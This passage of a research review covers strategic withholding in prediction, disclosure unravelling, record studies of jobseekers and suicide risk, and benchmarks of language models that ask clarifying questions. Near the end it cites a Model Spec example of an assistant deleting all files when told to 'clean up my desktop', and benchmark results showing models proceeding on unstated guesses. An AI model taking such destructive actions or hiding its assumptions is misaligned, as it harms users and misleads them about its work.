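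The college would gain nothing by using a rule that isn't truthful. For any such rule, there is a truthful one that gives each person the best result they could have obtained by deleting inputs, so the decisions are the same. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove that every truthful classifier works like a set of alternative application forms. Each form requires certain inputs, and the college accepts anyone who passes at least one form they can complete.

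They propose three ways to build one. The first finds the rule with the fewest errors by solving a minimum cut, a standard network problem. A link of infinite capacity prevents the rule from rejecting a full record while accepting a reduced version of it. This method is optimal if the college knows how common every combination of inputs is, but with a limited sample and many inputs, it was about as accurate as random guessing. The second method trains a classifier for each form on the people all the other forms reject, and repeats this until the errors stop falling.

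The third method adapts logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and accepts people whose total is high enough. Krishnaswamy and colleagues code every input as zero or more, count a missing input as zero and forbid negative weights, so deleting an input never raises the total. For an input that counts against people, such as debt, developers can reverse the scale so that lower debt adds more to the total.

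The tests used credit records from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers deleted a fifth of the values at random to represent information that was missing but not deliberately withheld. Simulated applicants then withheld inputs whenever that helped them. The ordinary model in the table below is a logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value, which gives people a reason to hide anything worse than the value it would fill in. The truthful model is the adapted logistic regression. Both models used all the available inputs, sorted into categories.

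| Credit records | Ordinary model, full reporting | Ordinary model, strategic withholding | Truthful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The methods that ensure truthfulness lost between 0.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with a case in which nobody withholds information. The ordinary model lost between 9 and 28 points when applicants withheld information. This larger loss is close to a worst case, because the simulated applicants knew the model exactly. The ordinary model lost less in some other tests. With only four inputs from the Australian records, it lost half a point, because the values it filled in happened to count against applicants. All the methods need training records from people who withheld nothing, and a lender whose past applicants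 hid their bad results may not have any.

A system that asks questions would be truthful in this sense if "I'd rather not say" never led to a better result than an answer the person could have given. Developers can achieve this by treating silence harshly or by being lenient about bad answers. Harsh treatment hurts people who don't know the answer or have no document. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare these people to immigrants without a credit history and consider some of the harm inevitable, because a system that accepted people with no inputs would have to accept everybody. Their guarantee covers people who disclose, whereas Joren and colleagues guarantee a level of accuracy to people who decline.

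### How a voluntary question becomes compulsory

Staying silent can hurt people even if no rule punishes it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed why in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable, so sellers disclose. Economists call this unravelling.

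Suppose five applicants have hidden scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove their score or say nothing, and the decision-maker treats silent applicants as having the average score of everyone who is silent. If all five say nothing, each counts as a 3, so the applicants with 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. The remaining three have an average of 2, so the applicant with 3 discloses too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the applicant with 2 discloses. The last applicant can stay silent, but the decision-maker still knows that their score is 1.

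If nobody had been able to prove a score, all five would have counted as 3. The option to disclose raises the best applicant's rating by two points and lowers the worst applicant's by two, even though nobody has forced either of them to disclose.

Peppet, a law professor, applies this to privacy. Lawyers who want to protect personal information have mostly tried to give people more control over it. Peppet argues that control offers little protection against unravelling, because people can choose to reveal their information in exchange for a better deal, and those who refuse then seem to have something to hide. One of his examples is an American car insurer that offered discounts of up to 25 percent to customers who let it monitor their driving. If enough careful drivers accept, refusing starts to look like an admission of bad driving. Another is a company that was installing iris scanners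 across León, Mexico. Convicted criminals had to register and everyone else could volunteer. A company executive expected everyone to join, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

A formal right to decline a question can therefore be worth very little. Peppet instead considers rules that forbid asking for a fact, disclosing it or using it, and acknowledges that such rules are paternalistic.

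A predictive model can produce unravelling by itself. If developers include "no answer" as a possible input and train the model on how past applicants turned out, it will score silence at roughly the average for people who stayed silent. As better applicants start to answer, that average drops, and retraining lowers the score for silence again.

### Where unravelling stops

According to teaching notes from Duke University (2025), complete unravelling requires that the person with the information always has it, that the other side knows this, and that disclosure is free. Peppet cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner for a further exception, when people can easily fake the evidence.

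If each of the five applicants had to give up 1.25 points' worth of money or privacy to disclose, those with 4 and 5 would still do so. The applicant with 3 would be left with 1.75 after disclosing but would get 2 by staying silent, and so would stay silent along with the two below. If disclosing meant giving up more than 2 points' worth, nobody would disclose.

Disclosing sensitive information is worse for some people than for others. Suppose that the applicant with 5 stays silent because their proof would also reveal a psychiatric diagnosis, while the others have no such concern. The applicants with 3 and 4 disclose. The silent applicants, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 5, each receive their average of about 2.7. Those with 1 and 2 therefore have no reason to disclose, and the best applicant receives little more than half their true score.

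People who have no score to disclose have a similar effect. If the pool also includes five applicants who never took the test and whose true ability averages 3, the applicants with scores of 3, 4 and 5 still disclose. Those with 1 and 2 can now stay silent and pass as untested, so the decision-maker scores all seven silent applicants at about 2.6. The untested applicants lose almost half a point on average, in much the same way as the applicants who took only the ACT. They would gain if they could prove that they have no score, but this is often hard.

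Decision-makers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between senders, who held private information, and receivers, who had to act on what the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what had been withheld. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. In the example with five applicants, a decision-maker who always treated silence as a 3 would let the two weakest applicants keep benefiting from staying silent.

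The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. A large lender learns which of its silent borrowers repay, and a model trained on thousands of these cases has the feedback the receivers lacked. This exception therefore probably protects people better from an inexperienced official than from a well-trained model.

Posner's exception about fakes applies when nobody can prove an answer. Good applicants then can't distinguish themselves by giving it, and silence loses much of its stigma. A system that makes people's answers checkable reduces lying, but it also increases the pressure to answer.

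### A few chosen facts or many standard ones

People may welcome questions because they hope to explain what is unusual about their case. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) calculates how much they can expect to gain. In its model, a person has *n* yes-or-no characteristics that together determine an outcome, such as how serious an illness is. Every evaluator sees the standard characteristics, such as laboratory results. A machine evaluator also sees a large share of the others, the same ones for everybody. A human evaluator sees fewer of the others, but which ones depends on a conversation with the person. To give the human evaluator the best possible chance, Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation always brings out the facts that benefit the person most. The value of context is how much the person gains from those facts compared with an evaluation based on the standard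 characteristics alone.

This value is large when one fact changes the meaning of another. In one of their examples, the outcome is +*c* if the first two characteristics match and −*c* if they differ. An evaluator who knows only the first must estimate 0, and learning the second moves the estimate to *c* or −*c*. Testosterone similarly changes the meaning of the emergency-room patient's haemoglobin value.

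But people often don't know which of their characteristics matter, so Iakovlev and Liang average the value of context over all the relations between characteristics and outcome that a person considers possible. Their first main assumption is that the person has no idea how the non-standard characteristics differ in their effects, or whether a yes is better than a no. Their second is that a longer list of characteristics makes the relation more complicated without making the outcome easier to predict. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows.

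For example, suppose there are 20 characteristics, none of them standard, and each of the 2²⁰ possible combinations has its own outcome, drawn independently at random. An evaluator who learns two facts about a person estimates the average outcome over the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations that share them. Averages over so many independent outcomes are nearly identical, with a standard deviation 1/512 that of individual outcomes. There are 190 pairs of facts to choose from, but even the most favourable pair would typically raise the estimate by less than 1 percent of the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With more characteristics, the number of possible choices grows exponentially. The advantage of choosing, measured in standard deviations of the averages, grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm, while the standard deviation itself shrinks exponentially.

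Someone who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore prefer the machine once there are enough characteristics. If the human sees 10 percent of them and the machine 90 percent, 14 are enough, under mild conditions on how the person values the result. Rounded down, the human then sees one characteristic, which leaves 8,192 possible combinations of the rest, while the machine sees twelve, which leaves four. The machine does better mainly because it has much more information, so the result is not strong evidence against tailored questions.

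The same theorem implies that someone who wants a high evaluation and dislikes risk, such as a worker whose wage will equal the evaluation, should prefer the human. A less informed evaluator stays closer to the average, which protects the worker from a very low wage. Iakovlev and Liang also show that their limit on the value of context holds when people choose which facts to disclose and the evaluator allows for their motives. Under these assumptions, selective disclosure helps people as little as honest explanation does.

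The result can fail if people know something about which facts matter. Iakovlev and Liang mention a patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Revealing such a fact can change the estimate substantially, no matter how many other characteristics there are. The result can also fail if only a few characteristics are relevant and a conversation can cover them all, or if people know that a yes answer generally counts in their favour.

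Medicine often meets these conditions. In the numerical case with independent outcomes, two patients who share 19 of 20 characteristics have outcomes no more alike than those of two strangers, and no doctor could learn from experience. But doctors know a good deal about which facts matter and why. The assumption of ignorance is more plausible for some of Iakovlev and Liang's other examples, such as a job applicant's hobbies or sleep patterns. Their result is still a useful warning about outcomes that depend on a very large number of facts. Family interviews by Lundberg and colleagues suggest that school grades may be one such outcome.

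Iakovlev and Liang assume that humans ask tailored questions and machines use standard inputs. They acknowledge that language models blur this division, but conclude that people who want accuracy should still prefer an algorithm with many inputs to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals fewer. However, a model that can converse may also have the many inputs. In the case with 14 characteristics and independent outcomes, the answer to one question explains almost none of the variation between people if the model has no other inputs. If the model already has the twelve recorded inputs, one more answer narrows the four remaining combinations to two and raises the share of variation explained from a quarter to a half.

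## Studies of records: what people's own answers add

In the theoretical example with 14 characteristics, one answer doubled the variation that a well-informed model could explain. Real answers may add much less, because the records may already contain the same information or because people may know little about their own future. Researchers can test this by collecting answers, waiting for the outcomes, and checking whether the answers would have improved a prediction made from records alone. Nobody acts on these predictions, so the people answering have little to gain by misreporting. The results are therefore closer to a best case than to what a lender or a benefits office could expect.

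### What jobseekers know about their prospects

Employment agencies try to identify people who are likely to stay unemployed so that they can offer help early. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts of whether 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany would each find a job within six months. One came from the jobseekers, who gave their chances as a percentage when an interviewer phoned them four to six weeks after they became unemployed. Another came from their caseworkers at the employment agency, who record a yes-or-no judgement as part of a first meeting of about 50 minutes. The third came from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier. Its inputs included age, education, the last job and seven years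 of employment and benefit history.

With a cutoff of 50 percent, the forest's forecasts were correct for 64.7 percent of the people, the jobseekers' for 63.0 percent and the caseworkers' for 59.7 percent. These differences were not statistically significant. None of the forecasts was very good, since predicting that everybody would find a job would have been correct for 53.2 percent.

Two forecasts can be equally accurate and still contain different information. To test for this, van den Berg and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts explained together. The forest alone explained 8.4 percent. Adding the caseworkers' judgements raised this to 10.2 percent, adding the jobseekers' forecasts instead raised it to 13.0 percent, and adding both raised it to 14.0 percent. The jobseekers evidently knew something that was not in their records, although most of the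 variation remained unexplained.

Treating every forecast as a yes or no makes the improvement from 0.084 to 0.130 look larger than it is. When the researchers used the percentages from the forest and the jobseekers, the forest alone explained 0.134 and the two together explained 0.174. The jobseekers' answers still added about 0.04, but that is an improvement of 30 percent, compared with 55 percent for the yes-or-no forecasts.

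Longer records would not have replaced asking people. The researchers also gave the forest monthly histories going back up to 25 years, with more than 1,800 inputs, but its performance hardly improved after the first hundred or so inputs. Finnish population registers have similar limits. In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, Kuikka found that even flexible models using these registers misclassified most of the people who became unemployed.

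The jobseekers in Germany were far too optimistic. Almost 80 percent of them put their chances of finding a job above 50 percent, and nearly half said they were certain to find one. The table lists the six most common answers.

| Stated chance of finding a job | People | Share who found one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 22.9% |
| 50% | 126 | 28.6% |
| 70% | 43 | 39.5% |
| 80% | 113 | 52.2% |
| 90% | 93 | 61.3% |
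| 100% | 560 | 66.4% |

A model can use these answers despite the optimism, because people who gave higher numbers did find jobs more often. It only has to learn that "100 percent" means about two chances in three. By contrast, caseworkers expected about 53 percent of the people to find a job, which was almost exactly right, but they were often wrong about which ones. The comparison is a little unfair to caseworkers, since they usually made their judgement weeks before the interviewer called, and by then a jobseeker might already have had some replies to applications.

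Pessimistic answers were the most useful. Among the fifth of jobseekers who put their chances at 50 percent or lower, only about 26 percent found a job, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. The formula that best combined the three forecasts also gives pessimistic answers more influence. It starts at 0.119, adds 0.237 if the forest predicts a job, 0.251 if the jobseeker does and 0.101 if the caseworker does, and predicts a job when the total is above 0.5. The forest and the jobseeker together bring the total to 0.607, and no other pair reaches 0.5, so the caseworker's forecast never changes the prediction. The jobseeker's answer overrides the forest's only when the forest predicts a job and the jobseeker doesn't.

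This rule was right for 66.2 percent of the people, about 17 more people than the forest got right by itself. Van den Berg and colleagues derived the rule from the same 1,158 people and had too few to test it on a separate group, so its advantage might shrink or disappear elsewhere. The sample was also somewhat unusual, since it included only people who agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their records, and these people found jobs more often than unemployed people in general.

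The jobseekers gave a forecast rather than facts about their circumstances. Someone who says "20 percent" may be ill, caring for a parent or simply gloomy, and the study's data don't show which. Asking for the reasons might yield more information, or it might miss what people sense about their prospects but can't put into words.

Above all, the answers had no effect on how anybody was treated. An independent company conducted the interviews, promised confidentiality and anonymity, and told people that the rules allowed the data to be used only for academic research. The study therefore cannot show that the answers would stay informative if an agency used them to make decisions. Jobseekers might understate their chances to get a place on a training course, or overstate them so that the agency would leave them alone. Either would also spoil the correction for optimism, because "100 percent"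 would no longer mean what it did when the model was trained.

Van den Berg and colleagues recommend that agencies have someone from outside the agency ask jobseekers for their forecasts, so that people do not answer strategically or try to make a good impression. They also recommend eventually using the answers in the agency's model. Once jobseekers learn that their answers will be used this way, an outside interviewer does little to prevent strategic answers.

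### Patients' answers and hospital records

A hospital patient may also know things that are missing from the file, and the consequences of overlooking them can be much worse. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017. Research assistants approached 2,532 patients, and 1,818 of them completed a questionnaire on a tablet. It had 67 to 97 questions, depending on earlier answers, and covered suicidal thoughts, psychiatric history, traumatic events and family history. Patients also took two short reaction-time tests. The questionnaire and tests together took 25 minutes on average.

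The clinician treating each patient estimated the chance that the patient would attempt suicide within one month and within six months. A program calculated a separate risk score from the patient's earlier hospital records. The researchers then looked for attempts in follow-up surveys and medical records. After adjusting for patients who dropped out, they estimated that 12.9 percent had attempted suicide within one month and 22.0 percent within six.

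The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures come from the 30 percent of patients kept out of the training data.

| Information used | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
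|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The patients' answers were the best single source. Adding them to the records raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.77 at one month and from 0.65 to 0.79 at six months. The standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the one-month improvement could easily be due to chance, but the six-month improvement is less likely to be. Adding the records to the answers improved the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is almost the reverse of the usual picture of elicitation, in which a few answers fill gaps in a file.

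This is partly because Nock and colleagues reduced each patient's records to a single score, which ignored the current visit, while the model could use every questionnaire answer separately. The questionnaire also covered matters that often appear in records, such as earlier treatment, so not all of its value came from personal inputs. Even so, the clinicians could read the same records and talk to the patient, and their predictions were less accurate than those based on either source. Nock and colleagues suggest that clinicians in a busy emergency department can't combine a long medical history as precisely as a model can, and that patients may keep some facts from them, such as childhood abuse.

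In routine care, a hospital would need to keep such a questionnaire as short as possible, so the researchers let an algorithm pick the 20 most useful items and combined them with the records. The AUC stayed at 0.77 for one month and fell from 0.79 to 0.78 for six months. A version with ten items did as well or better over part of the range. All patients got the same items, so the study shows that a short fixed form can do nearly as well as a long one, but not whether choosing questions for each patient would do better.

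The predictions from the 20 items and the records could help a hospital decide where to concentrate intensive care. The 28.7 percent of patients with the highest scores made 64.8 percent of the suicide attempts in the first month. About 31 percent of these patients attempted suicide, so a hospital that used the model to decide on compulsory admission would detain many people who were not going to harm themselves in that period. Patients who knew the model was used this way would have a strong reason to hide suicidal thoughts. The researchers built the model years after the patients had left, so no score affected anybody's care.

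The researchers counted a suicide attempt if it was in the medical records or if the patient reported it in a follow-up survey, which may also have favoured the questionnaire. Someone willing to disclose suicidal thoughts on a tablet is probably also more willing to disclose a later attempt. If a patient concealed both, a low-risk prediction would count as correct unless a hospital had recorded the attempt. About 39 percent of patients missed the one-month survey and 33 percent missed the six-month one. Nock and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled the missing patients, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. The study also took place in only one hospital, and clinicians had to estimate each patient's risk if untreated, although many patients then received treatment.

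Earlier studies had found that missing answers predict suicide attempts, so Nock and colleagues added an input to their model for each section of the questionnaire to indicate whether answers were missing. Skipping the questions about trauma could therefore change a patient's risk score.

Good records can sometimes predict better than direct questions. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* (2025) describes a model based on patients' recent use of mental health services that reached an AUC of 0.83. The paper contrasts this with 0.59, reported elsewhere for a standard suicide screening questionnaire. The figures come from different studies, so they don't show that records are generally better, and the questionnaire is much narrower than the one Nock and colleagues used. But the paper also notes that many patients deny suicidal thoughts before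 they harm themselves. It suggests that clinicians could ask about earlier mental health treatment, which patients may find less uncomfortable to discuss.

Some of what patients know is already in their files, in a form that most models ignore. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* (2026) describes a study of 4,661 emergency patients with suicidal thoughts, in which researchers extracted facts about the patients' lives from clinicians' notes. Adding these facts to a model based on clinical data significantly improved its predictions of suicide attempts, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor. Many of these facts presumably came from the patients themselves. A system that read the notes before choosing its questions could avoid making people repeat something painful.

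### Causes that no question could have revealed

Jobseekers and emergency patients were answering questions about the next few months, but when an outcome is years away, much of what will determine it has not happened yet. One example is the contest to predict teenagers' school grades from data collected up to age nine, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The best predictions from the 160 teams were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on their method, so better algorithms were unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

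Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of these families to find out what the data had missed. In the published version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they report that they deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction. They also included some whose grades were close to it, to reduce the risk of misreading the unusual cases. Two researchers conducted each interview. The one who led it did not know how the child had done at 15, so that the questions would not steer the family towards an explanation. The other did know, and could ask follow-up questions at the end.

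The four cases below show the kinds of causes they found. The grade averages run from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | Likely cause | Could a question by age nine have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | not reported | low | Her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed | No |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, playing video games | No |
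| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives gave her steady support | Yes |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had severe conflicts with her mother | Probably, in more detail than the survey asked |

Bella's and Charles's setbacks came after the researchers last collected data, at age nine, so no question asked then could have revealed them. The researchers could have asked about Lola's neighbour and relatives at the time, but did not.

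Hennessey's case is the best argument for asking follow-up questions. At nine, she answered the survey's question about how close she felt to her mother with the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the later interview, she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from a child who was only a little distant from her mother. Asking her what she meant might have revealed much more.

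She might not have told it, though. The interview guide for the young adults begins with a warning that the researchers must inform the authorities if someone is harming children. A nine-year-old who heard a similar warning could well say nothing about fights at home.

Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 cases belong to each type, so the study can't show how much of the error better questions would have removed. It also relies on explanations people gave after the fact. Some children keep their grades up after losing a parent and others do badly despite having devoted neighbours, so interviews with a few dozen families cannot establish how reliably such circumstances change a child's grades.

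The study does help to explain why collecting more facts may not be enough. Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + squared error in the model's estimate of their average

Prediction error can be divided into irreducible error and learning error. In an invented example, four children have identical data, but their grade averages turn out to be 2, 2, 4 and 4. A perfect model would predict the average, 3, and still have a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25, of which 1 is irreducible error and 0.25 is learning error. More training data could remove only the learning error, but a question that separated the two weaker students from the two stronger ones could also remove the irreducible error.

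But the question also splits the group in two, and the model then has to estimate two averages, each from half as many children. With many questions, the groups soon become tiny. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a simple model with 1,000 inputs would have 500,500 numbers to estimate if every pair of inputs could interact, and the contest provided data on 2,121 children for training. The researchers' interviews suggested that accurate predictions might need even more inputs than the 12,942 already in the data, such as whether a landlord had built a home gym for a boy who loved fitness. Very few children in any survey will have such a landlord, so a model would have almost no examples from which to learn how that answer relates to the outcome.

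The rarer a fact is, the more likely it is to be missing from a standard form, but the harder it is for a model to learn its effect on the outcome from past cases. This is a serious problem for asking each person about whatever is unusual in their life. Expert knowledge can sometimes supply what the model can't learn, as it does with testosterone and haemoglobin, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that comparable knowledge exists about how children's lives turn out.

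Asking later would help with events such as Bella's and Charles's. Lundberg and colleagues think outcomes very close in time, such as one day away, may be much easier to predict. A school that asked its students every term where they did their work could have learned about Charles's basement within weeks. However, a prediction made closer to the outcome leaves less time to act on it.

### When answering makes a prediction worse

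An answer can make a prediction worse, even if the answer is true and the model has plenty of data. Joren and colleagues show how with an invented example of 101 people, 50 with a condition and 51 without. One model ignores age and sex, and the other requires everybody to report both.

| Group | True condition | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex | Errors if people can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
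| 25 young women | all have it | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 old men | all have it | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 old women | none have it | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 27 young men | none have it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 24 | 0 |

The model without age and sex cannot distinguish between these people, so it predicts that nobody has the condition, which is right for 51 of them. The model with age and sex predicts that everybody except the young men has it. Overall, it makes fewer than half as many errors. But the predictions for all 24 old women were correct before they gave their age and sex and wrong afterwards. The young men gave the same information, and their predictions did not change.

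A simple model can easily go wrong in this way. Suppose it adds a fixed number of points for being a woman and another for being old, and predicts the condition when the total is high enough. To identify the young women and the old men, either set of points must be enough on its own. An old woman gets both, so the model wrongly predicts the condition for her too. Only a model that treats each combination of age and sex separately can get all four groups right.

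Joren and colleagues' solution is a "participatory system" that lets people decide whether to report their information. In the example, young women and old men report their age and sex because doing so improves their predictions. Old women and young men decline, and get their predictions from the model that ignores age and sex. Nobody gets a wrong prediction, and 51 people keep their information private.

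People who decline to give their age and sex still reveal something, because in this example they must be old women or young men. The system protects them by not using the refusal against them. It gives them the prediction of a model trained on everyone's data, with age and sex left out. Nock and colleagues' model, by contrast, could treat missing answers as a sign of risk.

### Opting in, and the guarantee for those who decline

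A participatory system must give people who decline to share personal information predictions at least as accurate as those of a model that doesn't use it. Each additional answer must also reduce the expected error for the group of people who give it. Both guarantees apply to group averages, so an individual can still get a worse prediction after answering.

To build such a system, developers train a collection of models that use different combinations of the personal attributes, including some trained on the members of a single group. They assign the most accurate suitable model to each combination of answers a person might give. Then they use data they have set aside to test whether each further answer reliably improves the predictions. If it doesn't, the system drops that question for those people.

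The system can offer a single choice between reporting everything and reporting nothing, let people choose which facts to report from a menu, or ask for one fact at a time. Asking for one fact at a time can show people more accurately how much they gain from each answer. In the intensive-care example, a menu would show HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over a gain of 3.7 percent for reporting their HIV status and 16.7 percent for reporting their age as well. Subtracting one from the other would give the wrong gain for age, 13 percent, because the 3.7 percent is an average that includes younger patients. A system that asks one question at a time can give the correct figure of 21.5 percent.

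Joren and colleagues tested their systems on six sets of clinical records. The personal attributes were age and sex in three sets; age, sex and race in two; and age and HIV status in one. The table shows error rates for logistic regression, which works much like the points model described above.

| Prediction | Patients | Everybody must report | All-or-nothing choice | One question at a time | Groups that mandatory reporting made worse off |
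|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 1 of 6 |
| Death from cardiogenic shock (eICU database) | 1,341 | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 1 of 8 |
| Death from cardiogenic shock (MIMIC database) | 5,289 | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 3 of 8 |
| Death within five years, colon cancer | 29,211 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 1 of 6 |
| Death within five years, lung cancer | 120,641 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 4 of 6 |
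| Death in intensive care | 7,797 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 0 of 4 |

Mandatory reporting made predictions worse for 10 of the 38 groups, including men aged 30 to 60 in the sleep apnoea data. The losses were small, at most 1.3 percentage points, and a few may be false alarms, since the researchers accepted a 10 percent chance of error for each of the 38 groups. But the standard model, which required patients to disclose attributes such as age, race or HIV status, also gained very little from them, between −0.1 and 1.3 points overall. Mandatory reporting made predictions worse for 14 of the 38 groups when the researchers used random forests instead of logistic regression.

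The systems that asked one question at a time had lower error rates on all six datasets and requested 58 to 92 percent of the information the standard model required. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using separate models for different groups, which developers could do even if everybody had to report. The all-or-nothing system also gave people a choice, but its error rates were within 0.2 points of the standard model's.

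Those gains also varied widely. On the two cancer datasets, which are by far the largest, the error fell by less than one point. The biggest drop was on the eICU data, but the results for single groups there are rough, because testing used only a fifth of the 1,341 patients, or about 34 in each of the eight groups. The guarantee also did not always hold for new patients. On the MIMIC data, one group got worse predictions after reporting, even though the system had passed its tests on the earlier data.

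A more common way to handle people who decline is to guess the missing attribute from the rest of their data. Joren and colleagues found that a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by as much as 5.4 points. On the intensive-care records, one model with guessed attributes had an overall error rate of 29.4 percent, compared with about 21.7 percent for a model that never used them, so people who declined would have been worse off than if the hospital had never asked.

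In these tests, the researchers simulated patients' decisions about whether to disclose their age, sex, race and HIV status, which were taken from the records. They assumed that people report a fact whenever the expected improvement in their prediction outweighs the burden of revealing it, and in the main tests they assumed that this burden was low. They also assumed that everybody wants an accurate prediction and that nobody lies, which would not hold for many loan applicants.

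The guarantee could also weaken over time. If some people decline to answer, the data the system collects in use will come mainly from those who do. Joren and colleagues warn that developers who retrain their models on such data could be misled, and could become unable to check how well the system works for some groups. Adjusting for this is an open problem. Developers could ask people to volunteer information purely to improve the system, but would have to make sure that those who refused were not disadvantaged.

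The approach works best for a few common attributes, because developers need enough patients in every group to measure the benefit of an answer. Ten yes-or-no questions would divide patients into 1,024 groups. By default, the method also requires each group to have more patients than the model has inputs. A model with 49 recorded inputs, like the ones for cardiogenic shock, would need training data from at least 50 patients who took testosterone before it could give the man in the emergency room any estimate of the benefit of answering.

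## Benchmarks of language models that ask questions

The methods described so far choose from questions that developers prepared in advance, and most need past records to learn what each answer means. A large language model can write its own questions, and its training text already covers topics such as testosterone and haemoglobin. But it can also answer immediately, using only what the user has typed, so developers have to train or instruct it to ask first.

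In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) treated asking as a protection against doing the wrong task. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", so the model must judge when a question is worth the interruption.

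The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. Under the new version, models should also be truthful about their uncertainty, so a model that proceeds on a guess should presumably tell the user that it is guessing. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice.

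Context can spare people needless questions about their preferences, but it helps less with facts that may never have come up in conversation, such as a hormone treatment.

Models often neither ask for missing information nor state their assumptions. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models on requests for legal advice that lacked a fact on which the case depended. In 4 to 7 percent of their replies, the models pointed out that information was missing. In 27 to 35 percent, they gave advice for several possible versions of the missing fact, which is one way of proceeding on a stated assumption. In 34 to 41 percent, they simply predicted the verdict. The remaining replies gave general advice that ignored the missing fact.

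### How researchers test asking

To test whether a model asks well, researchers start with a problem whose answer they know. They remove one or more facts that the answer depends on and give the model the rest. The model may then ask questions, and a program that holds the missing facts replies. If the model picks its questions from a fixed list, the program looks up the missing fact. If the model writes its own questions, the program is usually another language model, called a simulated user, playing the person. When the model stops asking, the researchers compare its answer with the correct one.

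The accuracy of a model's final answers is a poor measure of how well it asks questions, because the model can guess. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark of medical cases, has this weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a fairly small model answered 60 to 70 percent of MediQ's cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. QuestBench, which Li, Kim and Wang published in 2025, scores the model's choice of question instead. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. Since one good question always completes the task, QuestBench can't test whether a model stops asking when it has enough information.

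Huang and colleagues extended this approach to problems with several missing facts. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, was released in August 2026 and contains 5,251 problems covering mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 questions. For every subject except the game, they calculated *k*, the smallest number of unknown facts that would determine the answer whatever they turned out to be.

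They illustrate *k* with an animal that can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify it. No two of these facts would always be enough, so *k* is 3. A particular animal may need fewer questions. The answer about gills alone identifies a shark, but a turtle may take all three.

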